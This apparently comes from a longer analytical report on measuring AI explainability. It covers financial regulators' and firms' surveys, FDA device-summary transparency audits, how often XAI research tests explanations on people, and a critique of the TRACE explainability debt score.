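
The firms decide which systems are highly important, mainly from their own point of view. The 2024 definition covered the size of the business affected, the number of customers, the model's role in business decisions and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. A model that refuses a few hundred people a year could rank low on all of these, although each refusal matters a great deal to the person refused. Wraight adds that highly important systems fell from 16% to 7% of the total, even though their number grew, so the 53% applies to a small part of what firms use.

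The survey also counts systems rather than firms or decisions. The ten firms that reported the most systems account for 43% of the total, so one of them could shift the industry figure by replacing a group of its own models with a vendor's product. A system that makes a million decisions also counts the same as one that makes a hundred.

In 2024, third parties supplied 65% of AI systems in human resources, the highest share of any business area, and 64% of those in risk and compliance. If a bank used AI to help reject a job applicant that year, there was a good chance that another company had built the system.

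In 2026, 54% of firms said it was hard to apply model-risk management principles to vendors' models, and 34% said limited transparency was a major constraint on adopting third-party AI. The 81% that rely on vendors' assurances and contracts could have anything from full access to the factors behind each score to only a promise that the model is accurate.

The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which lets UK regulators oversee the resilience of the services they provide to financial firms. This oversight may help keep a lender's model running, but the lender remains responsible for checking the model and explaining its decisions.

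Some organisations may become less dependent on vendors by writing more of their own software. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people across many industries, 32% of whom worked for organisations that had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools. A lender that built its own credit model this way would have access to everything it needed to explain the model's decisions. If it only built a program that sends credit applications to another company's language model, it would still depend on that company.

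### What regulators can add

Supervisors can inspect documents and question staff, so they do not have to rely on a firm's own account of how well it understands a model. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, sets out examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The FCA drew them from its supervision, its discussions with the industry, and programmes in which firms test AI with the regulator's support. These examples can help firms understand what the regulator expects, but they cannot show how common a practice is. Firms that volunteer to test a system with their regulator are probably more careful than most.

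The survey suggests that practice lags behind policy. Among firms that completed the full questionnaire, 94% had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. A firm that does not monitor a model after launch may not know whether earlier explanations of the model are still accurate.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, covers financial authorities as well as the industry. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary of the survey by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists lack of explainability among the top-ranked risks, along with data protection, bias and unreliable output. It also notes that regulators, firms and vendors had distinctly different views of the key risks.

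Such differences are to be expected even if everyone answers honestly. A vendor can examine its own model, but a bank may see only the scores, and a regulator may see only the documents the bank could obtain. A ranking of risks also depends on what else worries people. Explainability could drop several places after a year of serious cyberattacks, even if organisations explained their decisions no better than before.

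In the Cambridge report, the Bank for International Settlements describes Project Noor, which aims to give supervisors their own tools for examining firms' AI models. If supervisors ran such tools on a sample of models, they could produce industry figures that did not depend on how firms rate themselves.

### Risks that firms recognise but do not address

The consultancy McKinsey asks organisations which AI risks are relevant to them and which they are working to reduce. According to its report *Building AI trust*, 40% of respondents to a 2024 survey identified explainability as a key risk in adopting generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to mitigate it.

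A separate McKinsey survey, on trust in AI, produced less dramatic figures, which appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Survey | Explainability relevant | Working on it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, 2024 | 40% | 17% | 23 points |
| Trust in AI, 2024 | 40% | 26% | 14 points |
| Trust in AI, 2025 | 36% | 23% | 13 points |

The first row, which is the one people quote, comes from a different series, so it is not the start of a trend. Respondents to the trust survey are more likely to know about explainability work. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the latest round ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and covered about 500 organisations, whose respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. This difference in respondents could explain why the share working on explainability was nine points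 higher than in the generative AI survey of the same year.

Between the two rounds of the trust survey, the gap between the share of organisations that considered explainability a relevant risk and the share working on it narrowed from 14 points to 13. Both shares fell, the first by four points and the second by three, so the gap narrowed even though a smaller share of organisations were working on explainability. A company that stops considering the risk relevant no longer adds to the gap, even if it does nothing about explainability.

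Some organisations may have good reasons to call explainability irrelevant. A lender that uses a published scorecard has little left to explain about its model, while another lender may never have thought about the question, and both would give the same answer. "Working on it" is just as broad, since it could mean installing explanation software, rewriting refusal letters or holding a meeting to discuss the issue.

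The comparison with other risks is more informative, because the same respondents assessed each risk in the same way. In the latest round, 74% considered inaccuracy relevant and 71% were working to reduce it, a gap of three points. Explainability ranked eighth of the 15 risks for relevance. Organisations that recognise explainability as a risk seem to give it less attention than inaccuracy, which is understandable, since wrong answers cost them money directly.

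McKinsey sells advice on these subjects, and *Building AI trust* uses the 40% and 17% figures to argue that companies should invest in explainability and set up specialist teams. This commercial interest is a reason to look at the less striking series as well, though not to think the figures are false.

### What physicians wanted in 1981

In 1981, long before neural networks gave medical advice, Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe published a survey of physicians' attitudes to computer systems that advise on diagnosis and treatment. Of the abilities such a system might have, the physicians rated explaining its advice highest, and they considered it much more important than never making a mistake.

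Shortliffe had developed MYCIN, an experimental program that recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules written by hand. A physician could ask MYCIN why it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules it had applied. Faithful explanations were relatively easy to provide with this kind of system, so developers could build what the physicians were asking for.

The survey shows that the demand for explanation predates black-box models. It is weaker evidence that physicians needed explanations to make good decisions, because the respondents were describing imaginary systems and some had signed up for a course on medical computing. The later experiments also found that people's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations improve their decisions.

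### What makers of medical AI disclose

A document audit avoids the problem of self-report. Researchers decide in advance what a document should contain, then check whether it does. For medical devices, they can use the summaries the FDA publishes when it authorises a product.

In 2025, John Lin and colleagues examined the summaries of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 1995 and 2023. The summaries did not give the study design for 46.7% of the devices, the size of the training sample for 53.3%, or the patients' age, sex or ethnicity for 95.5%.

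*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) covers 1,012 devices authorised up to the end of 2024 and scores each device's summary out of 17 on how much it reveals about the data, the model and its performance. The average score was 3.3. More than half of the summaries gave no measure of performance. Devices authorised after the FDA and its partners issued good-practice principles in 2021 scored only 0.88 points higher than earlier ones.

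These audits do not measure whether a device explains its results. A maker could score 17 out of 17 for a device that marks a spot on a scan without giving a reason, and another device might display an explanation that its summary does not mention. The makers may also have given the FDA, or hospitals that asked, much more information than the public summaries contain.

But the audits are relevant to the main alternative to explanation. Babic and colleagues and the transplant society think clinicians can rely on a black box if there is good evidence that it works. To follow this advice, a hospital has to find out whether a device performed well on patients like its own, and for most devices the public summary doesn't include this information.

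### How often researchers test explanations on people

Ashley Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory carried out a similar audit of the research literature in 2025. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate an explanation method. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported a study with human participants.

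Meike Nauta and colleagues reported a very different figure in an earlier review of more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that about one in five papers included an evaluation with users, and a third relied only on examples that looked convincing.

Most of the difference probably comes from what the two teams counted. Suh and colleagues included any paper that used the relevant keywords. Many of these would have applied an existing method to a task such as predicting crop yields, without claiming anything about how people understand it. Their search could also have missed studies that described their participants in unusual terms. Nauta and colleagues looked only at papers that proposed something new, where a test with users would be most useful. One in five is therefore the fairer figure for developers of explanation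 methods, at least for those years, while 0.7% better reflects how little of the whole literature a hospital or lender could use to judge whether an explanation helps anyone.

Both figures count any test, regardless of its size or who took part. For example, a developer who asked ten students whether they liked a heat map would have counted towards both.

### Scoring one organisation's gap

A company can't learn the size of its own explainability gap from an industry survey. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes measuring it continuously with an "Explainability Debt Score", the share of a system's decisions that the organisation cannot explain well enough to meet its own standard.

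Each week, the organisation takes a sample of 500 decisions and gives the explanation of each one a quality score:

$$Q = 0.5\times\text{confidence} + 0.3\times\text{agreement} + 0.2\times\text{stability}$$

Confidence is the proportion of the variation in the model's predictions that SHAP attributes to the eight most important inputs. Agreement is how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the inputs. Stability is how closely this week's explanations resemble last week's for similar cases. An explanation fails if *Q* is below 0.75, and the debt score is the proportion of explanations that fail.

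Suppose an explanation has a confidence of 0.80 and a stability of 0.95. The top five inputs form ten pairs. If SHAP and LIME rank eight of those pairs in the same order, agreement is 0.60, *Q* is 0.77 and the explanation passes. If they agree on only seven, agreement drops to 0.40, *Q* is 0.71 and it fails. A difference of one pair changes the result, though it might not matter to the person asking for an explanation.

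The explanation for the lender's refused applicant gets a perfect score. Confidence is 1 because there are only two inputs, agreement is 1 because SHAP and LIME both rank debt above job tenure, and stability is 1 as long as the model stays the same. But the applicant does not learn that changing either fact would have been enough to reverse the refusal, and neither the applicant nor the loan officer learns that the figure comes from thirty borrowers. The formula would also miss a case where SHAP and LIME agree but are both unfaithful.

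Pathak applied the framework to a financial company's fraud detection system, which processed 50,000 transactions a day. Over twelve months, the system's accuracy stayed at about 98.5% while its debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23. Transactions above $10,000 made up 12% of the volume but 78% of the debt. Pathak oversampled these transactions, which may account for some of the concentration. It is still reasonable to conclude that explanations can get worse while accuracy stays the same, and that an average can hide the cases that matter most.

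His main claim is that the company could have predicted six months in advance that it would fail an audit. The published numbers do not support this. He puts the limit at 0.25 and treats the week 52 audit as the point when the system exceeded it, but the score that week was 0.23. He also reports that the score was rising by 0.008 a week. At that rate it would have risen by about 0.41 over the year, but it rose by 0.12. Starting from 0.17 in week 26, it would have reached the limit in week 36, but he says the method projected week 50.

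The account of how he collected the data is also inconsistent. In one part of the paper, the company measured the score every week from launch and received warnings months before the audit. In another, nobody was measuring the right thing, and the problem came to light after the auditors had left, in an investigation that took months. This matters because fitting a line to past scores is much easier than predicting an audit result in advance.

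Nobody has yet checked the score against an independent outcome, and Pathak leaves the comparison with real audit results to future work. In the case study, the auditors asked the company to explain one refused transaction, and it could not do so to the required standard. The 23% figure comes from the score itself, with a threshold that the company's own staff and advisers chose. Pathak also presents TRACE as a way to comply with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which he says has applied since August 2026, although the EU has postponed that date.

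An organisation could check in a few weeks whether its quality scores for explanations measure its explainability gap. It would draw 200 past decisions at random, half with explanations that scored high for quality and half with explanations that scored low, and ask auditors who had not seen the scores to judge whether each explanation was accurate and sufficient. The auditors would need access to the model so they could change an input and see whether the output changed as the explanation implied. If they rejected about as many high-scoring explanations as low-scoring ones, the scores would not be measuring the gap.
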